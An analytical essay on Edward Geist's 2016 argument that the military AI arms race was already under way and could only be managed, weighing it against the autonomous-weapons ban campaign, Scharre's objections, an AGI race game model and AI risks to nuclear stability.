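# Geist's argument that the AI arms race cannot be stopped, only managed

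## What Geist argued in 2016 and the campaign it answered

*It's already too late to stop the AI arms race* (2016) is a four-page essay by Edward Moore Geist, a historian of nuclear weapons and civil defence. It was published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a journal on nuclear weapons, climate change and emerging technologies. The essay responded to campaigners who wanted governments to ban weapons that choose and attack targets on their own, and who hoped a ban would keep artificial intelligence (AI) from becoming a new field of military competition. Geist thought the competition had already begun and that some of the riskiest military uses of AI were not weapons of that kind. Geist concluded that AI researchers should start work that would help make later agreements possible.

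Four terms are central to the dispute. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further action by a human operator. A drone that a distant pilot steers and fires does not qualify. An arms race is a competition in which rival states build up weapons or military technology in response to one another. Two countries that buy tanks for unrelated reasons are not in an arms race. Arms control means agreed limits on developing, testing, deploying or using weapons, ranging from rules on conduct to outright bans. A preventive ban is a treaty that prohibits a weapon before armed forces have widely deployed it.

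Geist recommended Track II diplomacy, which is informal talks between experts from rival countries who do not speak for their governments. These talks can continue when official ones have stopped, which is why an essay on relations with Russia in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* urged civilians to open "Track 2" dialogues. The Pugwash Conferences, a well-known precedent, brought scientists together to discuss nuclear arms, and *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) presents them as an example for AI researchers to follow.

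Geist came to the subject from Cold War history. *Edward Geist*, an undated profile from Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), lists a 2013 doctorate in history from the University of North Carolina and a dissertation comparing Soviet and American civil defence. It describes Geist as a MacArthur Nuclear Security Fellow who previously held a fellowship at the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute. Geist most likely held the MacArthur fellowship when the essay came out. An author page at the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, also undated, lists Geist as back at RAND as an associate policy analyst, probably later.

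The essay is on pages 318 to 321 of volume 72, number 5, the September/October 2016 issue, and the editors gave it no special prominence. Sinclaire (2016), announcing the issue for the *Bulletin*, began with nuclear questions for that year's US presidential candidates, including how many warheads the country needed and whether it should begin talks on banning them. The announcement then listed articles on the psychology of doom, covering cyber terrorism, climate change, nuclear weapons, Ebola and the fear of radiation. It listed Geist's essay under "Other Features", with pieces on biological threats and on financial incentives against proliferation.

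### The campaign and the 2015 open letter

By then the effort to ban autonomous weapons was more than three years old. A coalition of non-governmental organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in April 2013 to seek a preventive ban, and diplomats took up the question at the United Nations that year. A month after Geist's essay, Sauer (2016) reported in *Stopping 'Killer Robots'* that the Human Rights Council and the General Assembly's disarmament committee had both discussed the weapons, but that the main venue was the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) in Geneva, a treaty under which states restrict particular kinds of arms. Its members had held three informal meetings of experts and were due to meet again that December.

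AI researchers entered the debate as a group on 28 July 2015, when campaigners released the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in Buenos Aires. The institute is a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from AI. According to Tegmark's *Open letter on AI weapons* (2015), the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh announced the letter at a press conference. Walsh told Communications of the ACM (2015) that the aim was to "help move the UN talks along" after the CCW's meeting that April.

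When the letter launched, Tegmark counted over 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and over 11,000 other people among its signatories, including 14 current and past presidents of the field's professional bodies. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2015) welcomed the letter and put the number of researchers and related professionals above 3,000. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed, as did Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Steve Wozniak. The Future of Life Institute eventually recorded 34,378 signatures.

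The signatories' request was narrower than the phrase "killer robots" suggests. They wanted a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control", such as an armed quadcopter that could search for and kill people who met certain criteria. They expressly excluded cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones, for which humans make the targeting decisions. An article that accompanied the letter in The Conversation (2015) said that armed forces could still use any defensive technologies they liked.

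The signatories wanted to act early because they believed autonomous weapons would be feasible within years, in practice if not in law. If any major military power pushed ahead, they argued, a global arms race would be "virtually inevitable". Unlike nuclear weapons, autonomous weapons would need no costly or scarce materials, so every significant military could mass-produce them, and the signatories expected them to become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". They predicted that the weapons would then reach the black market, and through it terrorists, dictators and warlords. The signatories thought the weapons well suited to assassination, subduing a population and killing members of a chosen ethnic group.

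The signatories knew that replacing soldiers with machines might spare lives on the side that owned them but might also make it easier to go to war. They set these arguments aside because they thought the more important question was "whether to start a global AI arms race or to prevent it from starting". They reasoned that a ban would prevent the race by stopping any major power from moving first and obliging the others to follow. A week later, *Ban Killer Robots before They Become Weapons of Mass Destruction*, an essay in Scientific American, also called for an international agreement before the weapons could threaten global security.

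The signatories also cited as precedents the broad support of chemists and biologists for the treaties against chemical and biological weapons, and the backing of most physicists for the bans on space-based nuclear weapons and blinding lasers. They added that most AI researchers likewise had no interest in building AI weapons. AI researchers also had a professional stake, since a public backlash against such weapons could deprive society of the field's future benefits.

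### Roff's account of how the race would work

The short letter asserts that one power's advance would set off an arms race but doesn't explain how. Heather Roff, an international-relations scholar who helped draft the letter, supplied an explanation in August 2015 in a Defense One article, *The International-Relations Argument Against Killer Robots*. She defined arms races as interactive competitions in which rival states build up particular weapons, capabilities or personnel over time.

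Roff began by arguing that crude weapons improve. Anyone could already fit a quadcopter with sensors, software and a gun, though it would be indiscriminate and of little use against heavier arms. The autonomous land vehicle built for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had also been slow and clumsy, but three decades of public funding, prize contests and private investment had led from it to self-driving cars. Roff expected armed robots to improve in a similar way.

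The next step in the argument is that states are pushed along that path by what international-relations scholars call the fear of relative gains. Governments judge their strength against that of their rivals, so a rival's progress counts as a loss even when their own forces are no weaker. Roff found this fear in a speech by Bob Work, then US deputy defence secretary, who warned that if American technical superiority eroded too far, it would undermine conventional deterrence and add to instability in a crisis. To keep the lead, Roff argued, the United States would have to speed up its operations, disperse its forces and dominate information on the battlefield. Work himself pictured future combat with people and machines making decisions together and swarms of cheap unmanned systems in the field.

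If the United States began to fight in this way, or merely gained the ability to, rivals would want the same ability. (In an aside, Roff conceded that they already did.) Each side would look for further gains in AI and field more networked weapons to counter and survive the other's. Cheap components would allow more parties to compete. A credit-card-sized computer cost $30, and although early machines would need more than that, their programs would be far shorter than the F-35 fighter's 24 million lines of code. As the leading states advanced the technology, older and cruder versions would become easier for other states and non-state groups to obtain.

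Roff gave two reasons to fear such a competition. She argued that arms races in general make military disputes between the competitors more likely, and make those disputes more likely to escalate. A race in AI would add another danger, because letting machines process information and make decisions speeds up fighting and strains, or even removes, the existing chain of command. A human operator might still push a button but have no meaningful control over what followed. Roff therefore wanted to prevent a race among powerful countries with large militaries, and wanted the public to take a position on how many decisions machines should make. The Pentagon's existing directive on autonomy did not settle the matter, since it allowed fully autonomous weapons if the relevant under secretaries approved them.

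### Geist's reply

Geist accepted that military competition in AI was dangerous. The disagreement was over whether anyone could still prevent it, and over whether autonomous weapons were the right place to begin. Set out as premises and a conclusion, the reasoning in Geist's essay is this:

1. AI research and defence applications have a long shared history.
2. Because of that history, an AI arms race is already well under way.
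3. Some of the riskiest military applications of AI do not select and engage their own targets, so they are not autonomous weapons.
4. A ban on autonomous weapons therefore cannot keep AI from becoming a field of military competition.
5. AI and robotics researchers should accordingly help to manage the race, by cultivating a security culture, monitoring developments in AI weapons and building the basis for Track II diplomacy. In this way they can begin to lay the foundation for future arms-control agreements.

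The 2015 signatories had described a choice about whether to start a race. Geist argued that this choice was no longer open in 2016 because the race had already begun, and traced the competition to the research field's long connection with defence. Some of Roff's own material points the same way, since the Pentagon was already pursuing an AI-assisted lead and its rivals already wanted the same. Roff, however, offered these facts as signs of where things were heading if nobody intervened.

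Geist's claim is about military technology and does not require that companies or civilian laboratories also be in an arms race. The term "arms race" remains in dispute. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reports that scholars tend to reject it for AI competition as a whole because AI is a general-purpose technology, but cites Geist among those who see room for an arms race in AI's military applications.

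The point about targeting is separate, and would hold even if the race had not begun. A treaty on autonomous weapons covers a system because of what it does at the moment of attack. A ban of the kind the signatories proposed would not cover software that finds targets for a human crew or advises a commander on when to strike. Such uses might still have serious consequences. RAND's commentary *Will Artificial Intelligence Undermine Nuclear Stability?* (2018) argues that AI could make nuclear war more likely even if it never directly controlled a nuclear weapon.

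Managing an arms race means reducing its dangers on the assumption that it will continue. Geist assigned much of the preparatory work to AI researchers. This included building a security culture, a set of shared habits for considering the military uses of their work, watching for them and responding to them. Monitoring would keep researchers informed about what armed forces were developing, and they could discuss it through informal contacts with colleagues in rival countries. The 2015 signatories had given researchers a different role, comparing them with chemists and biologists, who had mostly declined to make weapons and had supported treaties. Geist asked researchers to take on continuing work that did not depend on a treaty being within reach.

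Geist still favoured arms control. The programme was meant to lead to future agreements, and Geist drew on the history of arms control for other technologies to support it, much as the signatories had cited the treaties on chemical weapons and blinding lasers. Geist objected to using a preventive ban on autonomous weapons to head off an arms race. Geist wanted the groundwork to come before the agreements, and attention to extend to military AI that such a ban would not cover.

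At the end of the year, Ivers (2016) reviewed the *Bulletin*'s coverage of new technologies and asked whether any of them posed a danger comparable to nuclear weapons or global warming. Ivers named Geist's essay one of the year's five best pieces on emerging technology and called it "a rich tour of the subject". Ivers wrote that a ban on killer robots probably sounds like a good idea to the average person, but that the race had already begun because of the long history of AI research with the US and other militaries. Ivers presented Geist's proposal as advice to nations to take an informal approach "for now", while researchers developed a responsible security culture and practitioners worked towards future agreements through Track II diplomacy.

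## Was an AI arms race already under way, and could it still be stopped?

The title of Geist's essay says that an AI arms race had begun by 2016 and that it was too late to stop it. The second claim does not follow from the first, because rival states have sometimes limited an arms race years after it started.

Missile defence is a well-documented case. In the 1960s the Soviet Union began building interceptors around Moscow to shoot down incoming nuclear missiles, and in 1969 the US Congress approved an American system. Each side's defences gave the other a reason to build more missiles. In 1972 the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which allowed each of them two defended sites with at most 100 interceptors per site. Two years later they cut the allowance to one site each. The treaty lasted 30 years, until the United States withdrew in 2002. It curbed the competition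 in missile defence after construction had begun, although both countries went on adding nuclear warheads.

"Too late to stop" is therefore true only if military AI also lacks whatever made limits on missile defence possible. Geist probably did not mean anything so strong. The essay recommends laying the foundation for future arms-control agreements, which would be odd advice if no agreement could ever restrain the race. The title makes more sense if it means that a ban could no longer keep the competition from starting, though a later agreement might still limit it.

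### Military money and the early history of AI

Geist argued that the race had already begun, citing the long connection between AI research and defence. From the 1960s DARPA paid for much of the AI research at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon. In 1983 it began the Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent about $1 billion over a decade on machine intelligence and the hardware to run it. DARPA tied the research to three military products: a driverless vehicle for the Army, an automated assistant for Air Force pilots and battle-management software for the Navy.

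The driverless vehicle was the Autonomous Land Vehicle, an eight-wheeled machine with a video camera and a laser range finder. Its software searched the camera image for the edges of the road, plotted a path between them and steered along it. In a 1985 demonstration it covered about a kilometre of road at walking pace. Shadows and changes in light could cause errors, and DARPA had abandoned the vehicle by the end of the decade.

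Geist's abstract mentions "the history of AI weaponization" but names neither programme. Geist also named neither in *Is Artificial Intelligence Really an Existential Threat to Humanity?* (2015), an essay written for the Bulletin a year earlier and republished by TRANSCEND Media Service. In that essay, Geist told the history of AI through programs such as the General Problem Solver, an early attempt by Herbert Simon and the RAND researcher Allen Newell to build a general reasoning machine. The military example, DARPA's submarine-hunting drones, was current at the time.

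Strategic Computing supports the premise about shared history, but that history shows only that armed forces wanted AI and paid for it, not that they were in an arms race. An arms race needs at least two rivals responding to each other, and one government can fund military research for decades without being in one. Much of the political support for Strategic Computing came from alarm at Japan's Fifth Generation project, a civilian computing programme run by an American ally.

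The military analyst Paul Scharre told the Carnegie Council in an interview that the US Defense Department controlled 36% of the world's research and development spending in 1960 and controls about 3% today. Private companies now lead in AI, and armed forces have to get the technology from them. If there is a military race in AI, past military funding explains less of it than Geist's argument suggests.

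### Whether the competition counts as an arms race

Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, denies that there is an AI arms race. Scharre's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) applies a definition that the political scientist Michael Wallace proposed in 1979. Under this definition, an arms race occurs when two or more nations increase their military spending at abnormal rates at the same time, because of their rivalry and not for domestic reasons. The nations must be roughly comparable in strength, and their foreign and defence policies must depend heavily on each other. Wallace put normal growth in military spending at 4 to 5% a year after inflation. In an arms race, growth exceeds 10% and may reach 20 to 25%.

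Scharre conceded that the United States and China arguably meet the conditions about rivalry, but said they do not meet the one about spending. Bloomberg Government had identified $5 billion of AI research and development in the US defence budget for fiscal year 2020, about 0.7% of the total.

Figures from Geist's own time look larger. Conn (2017), in *Is an AI Arms Race Inevitable?*, reported that at the end of 2015 the Pentagon requested $12 billion to $15 billion for AI and autonomous weaponry in the 2017 budget, or between 2 and 3% of a total request of about $583 billion. But the category was loose and included war games and demonstrations of other new technology, so we can't tell from the two figures whether spending on AI rose or fell between 2017 and 2020. The purpose Bob Work gave for the new technologies is more telling, because he named the rivals they were meant to counter: "ensuring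 a continued military edge over China and Russia".

Scharre repeated the objection in an October 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez on the 80,000 Hours podcast. AI took about 1% of the US defence budget, Scharre said, and "That's not an arms race. That's not even a priority." The real priority, in Scharre's view, was the F-35 fighter, whatever senior officials claimed. The 1% figure came from Bloomberg research that was already a couple of years old, and the Pentagon had no good count of its own, so it is at best a rough guide to spending in 2025. Scharre thought the American and Chinese militaries were instead competing to adopt AI. Both could draw on roughly the same level of technology, and a lead of six to twelve months for American laboratories would mean little if the US military was five or ten years behind the frontier in using what they produced. The advantage would go to whichever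 force learned to organise itself around AI.

Geist could reply to the argument from spending that Wallace's threshold applies to a country's whole military budget. AI spending would have to grow from $5 billion to $75 billion in a single year to raise a $700 billion budget by 10% on its own. A competition in cheap software could be intense and still stay below that threshold, and the 2015 signatories feared autonomous weapons partly because they would be cheap. Scharre acknowledged that some scholars define arms races without a numerical threshold, although most look for some abnormal increase in spending or forces.

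Without a threshold, this reply makes it harder to tell an arms race from ordinary modernisation, in which armed forces buy new technology because it is useful. Geist would have to show that each side was responding to the other. Work's remarks are evidence of that on the American side, but the history of research funding is not.

Scharre's account of the danger helps Geist's argument despite the dispute over the label. Scharre described military competition in AI as a security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make others less secure and lead them to respond. Speed is the main example. If one side lets machines make battlefield decisions faster than people can, its rivals may feel forced to do the same, even if they distrust the machines. Work asked what the United States should do if its competitors' "Terminators" made faster but worse decisions. Scharre accepted the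 term "arms race in speed" for this problem, borrowing it from biologists who study how predators and prey evolve against each other. The result could be a form of war that leaves every side worse off. *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024) also holds that the competition has the dynamics of a security dilemma, even if it is not an arms race. Geist could accept that description, drop the phrase "arms race", and still argue that the competition needed managing.

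Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, argued in *The Algorithms of August* (2018) that AI is a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity or the combustion engine than to a battleship. He expected "many AI arms races" among numerous countries and some armed groups, with a blurred line between civilian and military work. On this view, Geist was wrong to speak of a single race. But being general-purpose also makes military AI harder to stop. Governments could limit missile interceptors without giving up anything their civilian economies needed, whereas the research behind a targeting system may also serve hospitals and car makers.

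Some writers also worry about the effects of saying that a race has begun. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguished the risks of race rhetoric from those of an actual race, and warned that the rhetoric could help start one. Governments that believe they are in a race may neglect safety and see cooperation as a way to lose. In *Killer Apps*, a 2019 Foreign Affairs essay, Scharre argued that the perception of a race was the real danger, because it would prompt everyone to rush to deploy unsafe systems.

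Deadlines can lead armed forces to accept safety risks even without a rival. Schedule pressure led the developers of the V-22 Osprey, a tiltrotor aircraft, to carry out only 33 of 103 planned tests of an aerodynamic hazard. That hazard later caused a crash that killed 19 service members. Scharre used the case to show how readily armed forces accept such risks when they want a new capability.

People who used the term "AI arms race" have changed their views of it. Heather Roff, who in 2015 explained how such a race would unfold, later wrote that the framing "misrepresents the competition going on among countries". In 2018 the Pentagon official Michael Griffin said that the United States was not yet in an AI arms race, though he thought one was possible. Two years later Will Roper, the US Air Force's acquisition chief, warned of falling behind in a "digital arms race with China". By October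 2026, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), the belief that a race was already under way had taken hold in the United States.

Geist's title is an example of the rhetoric that Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned about. In Geist's defence, he wrote the essay for researchers and asked them to watch the competition and prepare to limit it. The 2015 signatories had used the same language to argue for a ban. But a title that presents the race as settled fact is just as useful to an official who wants a larger budget, and Geist could not control who used it.

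### The military build-up after 2016

The case for some kind of race has become stronger since 2016. *Taxonomy to Regulation* reports that the US Defense Department had almost 700 active AI projects in 2021. Some of this work has moved from research into use. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) lists Project Maven as deployed. The Pentagon began that project in 2017 to pick out objects in drone footage. A system that armed forces already use is harder to give up than a research project.

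*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that China, like Russia, has set 2028 to 2030 as its target for major military automation. Simmons-Edler and colleagues used public information from 2019 to 2024 to list 26 examples of military systems from nine countries. Three are Chinese: ChatBIT, a command tool of the People's Liberation Army; the Jetank, an aircraft that carries a swarm of drones; and the JARI-USV-A, an uncrewed patrol ship. China had demonstrated all three but, as far as the public record showed, had not deployed them. Four of the twelve American systems, including Project Maven, were in deployment. The list shows that both countries were working on command software, uncrewed aircraft and uncrewed ships, but it can't rank them, because it is a selection and Chinese programmes are secretive.

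Parallel programmes are weaker evidence of an arms race than countries responding to each other's programmes. Simmons-Edler and colleagues write that uncertainty about the weapons' effects has fuelled "arms-race dynamics" and large investments in several countries, but say only that these investments "risk becoming" reciprocal. The clearest case of action and reaction comes from Ukraine. Scharre told the Carnegie Council about innovation there in jamming and in autonomy to counter it. Jamming cuts the link between a drone and its pilot, but a drone that can steer itself to the target does not need that link. Russia has also deployed the Abzats, a vehicle designed to counter drones.

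On the broad definition, an AI arms race was under way by 2026, at least between Russia and Ukraine, and probably between the United States and China. The evidence for 2016 is thinner. American officials were already seeking an AI-assisted lead over named rivals, but a history of defence funding could not prove Geist's claim that a race was "well under way".

### Stopping a race after it has begun

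Toby Walsh, who led the 2015 open letter, soon agreed with Geist that an arms race had begun. In 2017 he told Conn that one was "happening amongst militaries around the world already, today", and gave this as a reason for joining the campaign for a ban. He worried that armed forces would field "stupid AI" that could not tell soldiers from civilians and that despots and terrorists could easily misuse. The letter had presented a ban as a way to prevent a race. Walsh's position shows that campaigners could accept that a race had begun and still call for a ban, since a ban might also slow the race or outlaw its worst products.

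The computer scientist Dan Weld doubted that agreement in principle would achieve much. Conn had asked researchers about one of the 23 Asilomar AI Principles, which says that an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons "should be avoided". Weld also hoped to avoid a race, but asked whose fault it would be if one occurred. Each side could deny that it was racing, say that it was only making its weapons more accurate, and tell the other to relax.

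A game-theoretic model from RAND helps explain why blame is so hard to assign. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) study two countries trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thought in most or all economic and military tasks. Each country chooses a baseline or accelerated pace without knowing the other's choice. Acceleration means putting less effort into reducing risk.

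The country that reaches AGI first receives a payoff *A*, and the other receives *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the slower country wins with probability *x*, which is below one half. Acceleration by either country also lowers both countries' payoffs by *c*, which represents dangers such as losing control of the AGI or a war between great powers.

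Suppose both countries are holding to the baseline. A country that breaks away improves its chance of winning by 0.5 − *x*, and winning is worth *A* − *B* more than losing. It therefore accelerates if

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

If *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.25, the gain from breaking away is 0.25 × 80, or 20. The table shows each country's expected payoff for one shared cost below 20 and one above it.

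| Choices | Shared cost of 10 | Shared cost of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline | 60 each | 60 each |
| Only one accelerates | 70 for the faster, 30 for the slower | 50 for the faster, 10 for the slower |
| Both accelerate | 50 each | 30 each |

With a cost of 10, a country does better by accelerating, whatever its rival does. It gets 70 instead of 60 against a cautious rival, and 50 instead of 30 against a fast one. In this prisoner's dilemma, both countries accelerate and get 50 each, although each would have got 60 if both had held back.

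With a cost of 30, a country that breaks away from mutual restraint lowers its payoff from 60 to 50, so restraint becomes rational if it expects its rival to hold back too. If it expects the rival to accelerate, it still does better by accelerating, for a payoff of 30 instead of 10, because it will bear the shared cost either way. Mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are therefore both stable. Two governments could stay in a race that neither wanted, each truthfully saying that it was racing because of the other, as Weld described. Abraham and colleagues conclude that the countries would need a shared view of the danger and ways to verify each other's conduct.

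The model describes a race to AGI that ends when one country gets it first. Geist's race is over military AI, which armed forces adopt in many forms over many years, with no point after which a rival's response stops mattering. The model also gives both countries the same costs and the same information, while the dangers of military AI may fall unevenly. For these reasons, we can't use its numbers to judge whether a race in military AI can be stopped.

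A long competition may leave more room for restraint. Abraham and colleagues cite a standard result that sufficiently patient players can sustain cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma repeated for an indefinite number of rounds, because each knows that cheating will bring retaliation. They also analyse a version of the AGI race in which the countries choose again each round until someone succeeds. Restraint is easier there when success in any one round is unlikely and when steady progress at the baseline pace brings greater benefits in the meantime. Such games can also end in mutual acceleration.

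All this depends on detecting cheating by a rival, and the difficulty of doing so is the best support for Geist's pessimism about stopping the race. The missile-defence treaty limited large radars and launch sites, which each side could watch by satellite. Scharre noted in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* that AI systems are much harder to count than ships or missiles. A software update can let a remotely piloted drone pick its own targets without changing how it looks from outside.

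## Would a ban on autonomous weapons miss the most dangerous military uses of AI?

Geist's other objection to the campaign was that some of the riskiest military uses of AI are not autonomous weapons. The 2015 essay that TRANSCEND Media Service republished, a review of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, suggests what kind of use Geist meant. Geist called Bostrom's fears about machines far more intelligent than people a distraction, and told policymakers to worry instead about DARPA's submarine-hunting drones, which could soon "upend longstanding geostrategic assumptions". Geist thought that AI only slightly more advanced than self-driving cars could do this kind of damage by making the dangers of the 20th century "faster, cheaper, and more deadly".

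### Finding submarines without attacking them

Several nuclear powers keep missiles on submarines because submarines are hard to find and therefore hard to destroy. The missiles are a second-strike force, meaning nuclear weapons that should survive an attack and can be used to retaliate. A government that trusts its second-strike force has little reason to fire first in a crisis, and its rivals have a strong reason not to attack.

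Suppose a navy scatters hundreds of unarmed drones across the waters where a rival's submarines patrol. The drones listen, software separates the sound of a submarine from the noise of the sea, and the network reports a position to headquarters. If the navy wants to attack, an officer has to send a ship or an aircraft. The network is not an autonomous weapon because it never engages a target, so a ban on autonomous weapons would not cover it. A ban would cover the same drones if the navy gave them torpedoes and let them fire on their own, but the rival's submarines would no longer be hidden in either case.

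If a country has four submarines at sea and the network finds each one with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one stays hidden is 1 − *p*⁴. The last column of the table instead assumes that the network finds either all four submarines or none.

| Chance of finding each submarine | At least one hidden, independent searches | At least one hidden, all found or none |
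|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9999 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.1 |

With independent searches, the force is almost perfectly safe when *p* is 0.1 and still fairly safe at 0.5, but at 0.9 it has only about a one in three chance of keeping at least one submarine hidden. The last column may be more realistic for AI, because a single software advance could expose every submarine of the same design at once.

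Even the worst figure in the table would leave an attacker with a one-in-ten chance of nuclear retaliation, which few governments would accept. An attacker would also have to locate all the submarines at the same moment and sink them before any could launch. But the submarines' owner would not know *p* and might have to guess it from a rival's budget and boasts. For the premise to hold, the tracking network only has to be good enough to frighten the owner.

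There is little evidence that such a network exists. The military systems that Simmons-Edler and colleagues listed include the TRITON, an American drone that can travel on or under the water and is designed for surveillance and hunting submarines. Its makers had demonstrated it, but the list records no deployment, let alone a network that can follow every missile submarine in an ocean.

### Geist's later work on AI and nuclear war

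Two years after the essay, Geist and a RAND colleague, Andrew Lohn, examined these fears more closely in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018). They drew on three workshops that RAND held in May and June 2017 to consider the world of 2040. Sixteen people, many of them RAND researchers, met in Santa Monica and looked for uses of AI in four imagined crises, such as a war in which Pakistan used nuclear weapons to force back an Indian invasion. Nineteen people, including prominent AI researchers and weapons experts from the national laboratories, met in San Francisco. Fifteen people, including officials from the Army, the Pentagon and the State Department, met in Arlington and discussed what governments could do.

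The participants broadly agreed that AI could badly weaken nuclear stability by 2040 but disagreed about how. A group of mostly nuclear experts in San Francisco concluded that AI could let a state track an enemy's retaliatory forces. Another group, which included a specialist in programs that generate realistic fakes, argued that a threatened state could always hide its launchers by deceiving the tracker, because machine-learning systems are inherently easy to fool. The findings are therefore divided expert opinion. Geist and Lohn also noted that the AI engineers who attended were probably more interested in safety than most of their profession, so the workshops may have under-represented people who expected AI to change little.

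The study's worked example was missile launchers that move by road or rail, which Russia and China rely on heavily. A RAND model showed that AI alone would not be enough to destroy them, because even if the attacker knew exactly where a launcher was, the launcher could drive away while the warhead was in flight. To be confident of hitting one launcher, the attacker would need three 475-kiloton warheads with a ten-minute flight time, or five 100-kiloton warheads. With cruise missiles launched from nearby, the attacker would need only one or two warheads. An attacker would therefore have to station weapons close to the launchers, where the other side could see them and conclude that it had to use its missiles or lose them.

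Geist and Lohn concluded that a tracking system "needs only to be perceived as capable to be destabilizing", and that one that almost worked might be more dangerous than one that did. They thought Russia was already reacting to such fears. Worried about its mobile launchers, it was investing again in large missiles in fixed silos, which it might have to fire during an attack rather than after it. It was also developing Status-6, a nuclear-powered underwater drone that would carry a huge warhead to the American coast and steer around defences on its own. If so, one side's progress in finding the other's weapons, which a ban would not cover, was pushing the other side towards more autonomous weapons.

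Geist and Lohn also considered software that advises leaders on whether to escalate. It would not be connected to the launchers, but leaders might come to trust it as much as a human adviser because it had beaten people in war games. An enemy might then corrupt its training data, feed it misleading signals, or attack in the belief that the software had been fooled. They also saw possible benefits, because a more reliable early-warning system could prevent retaliation for an attack that never happened. They expected the greatest danger just after a new capability arrived, before anyone understood its limits.

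By 2023, Geist's argument no longer depended on whether submarines and mobile launchers can hide. In *Deterrence under uncertainty*, published that year, Geist argues that AI could have a huge effect on deterrence even if it never makes retaliatory forces vulnerable. This makes Geist's objection to a ban harder to dismiss, because better hiding places or decoys might remove the danger from tracking, but a war could still start from misleading AI advice or a false warning.

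Two assessments from 2026 differ on where the danger lies, but neither puts it mainly in weapons that choose their own targets. Michael Horowitz, who in 2018 expected many AI arms races, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) that the more states trust their second-strike forces, the less likely they are to use AI in ways that could let a crisis escalate at machine speed. Submarine tracking could therefore do harm indirectly, by frightening a government into handing more of its warning and response to computers.

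Early warning is Horowitz's clearest example of how that could go wrong. In 1983 a Soviet system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it to be a false alarm. An AI system for the same task would have to learn from simulated attacks, because there are almost no real ones. Officers who trusted it too much might not question it as Petrov did, and a government might decide it needed fewer officers. Horowitz expects overconfidence to be worst when a technology is new, but says nobody can yet measure the effect because there is so little evidence of how armed forces will use AI in nuclear systems.

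The second assessment, AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), is more sceptical about AI advisers. It argues that political leaders would not give up the most important decision of their lives or follow a machine against their own judgement. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals published by China's armed forces found none for nuclear decisions, though secret projects would not appear in such a count. Participants in Geist and Lohn's workshops had disagreed about AI advisers, and the younger ones seemed more comfortable with the idea.

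According to AI Frontiers, AI also raises the risk that people will start a nuclear war, because it feeds an arms race, adds to misjudgement and shortens the time to decide. Glide weapons that use AI to manoeuvre around sensors could cut a leader's time to respond from 15–30 minutes to less than ten. A person can choose the target of such a weapon before launch, so a ban on autonomous weapons would not necessarily cover it.

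### What a partial ban could still do

These examples support Geist's premise, but they don't show that a ban is a bad idea. The treaty on blinding lasers leaves laser rangefinders legal, and few people consider that a flaw. A ban on autonomous weapons could be worth having if it prevented serious harm, even if it didn't cover more dangerous military uses of AI.

Sauer argued in 2016 that autonomous weapons would do serious harm. Autonomy is mostly software, and civilian companies sell much of what goes into it, so the weapons could spread easily to other states and to extremist groups. They could also cause a war that nobody chose. Stock-trading programs have reacted to one another in costly ways that their makers did not foresee, and two rival swarms of armed drones might do the same. No army could test for this in advance, because it would have only its own swarm to test. Roff had earlier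 voiced a similar fear about speed.

Sauer also argued that small, stealthy drones that attack on their own could be used for a surprise strike on nuclear weapons or their command systems. If so, Geist's distinction is less clear, because autonomous weapons are themselves among the threats to second-strike forces. Banning them would remove part of the nuclear danger that worried Geist, but would still allow the unarmed network that finds the targets.

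How much a ban would miss depends on its wording. Many campaigners and governments want "meaningful human control" over the use of force. Sauer explained that this requires an operator to know enough about the target, and have enough control over the weapon, to make a lawful decision, and that merely pushing a button in response to information from a machine is not enough. A treaty that required such control could restrict some software that recommends targets to a human crew, because it would apply to the quality of the human decision as well as to who fires, but it would not cover a system that only watches the sea.

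Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that software which advises commanders can shape lethal decisions yet fall outside a strict definition of autonomous weapons. They would instead apply extra oversight to any system that depends on modern AI and contributes to decisions about lethal force, even if it only advises or a person is in charge. Their examples include the TRITON and Lavender, an Israeli targeting system already in use. Rules that broad could cover much of what Geist feared. But they would govern testing and supervision, and governments would probably find it much harder to outlaw every system on the list.

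Geist's premise therefore refutes one claim made for a ban but not another. The 2015 signatories presented a ban as a way to prevent "a global AI arms race", but it could not do that if states remained free to compete in tracking, early warning and command software. Sauer wrote, more carefully, that a verifiable ban would stop the race in autonomous weapons, and the existence of other military uses of AI is no objection to that claim.

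Geist would need a further argument to show that a ban would be a mistake. One possible argument is that a ban would push money and talent into uses it did not cover. For example, after the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships, the major navies competed in building heavy cruisers. Another is that years of talks about killer robots would divert attention from more pressing nuclear dangers. Both arguments are plausible, but neither follows from the premise that a ban would miss the most dangerous uses.

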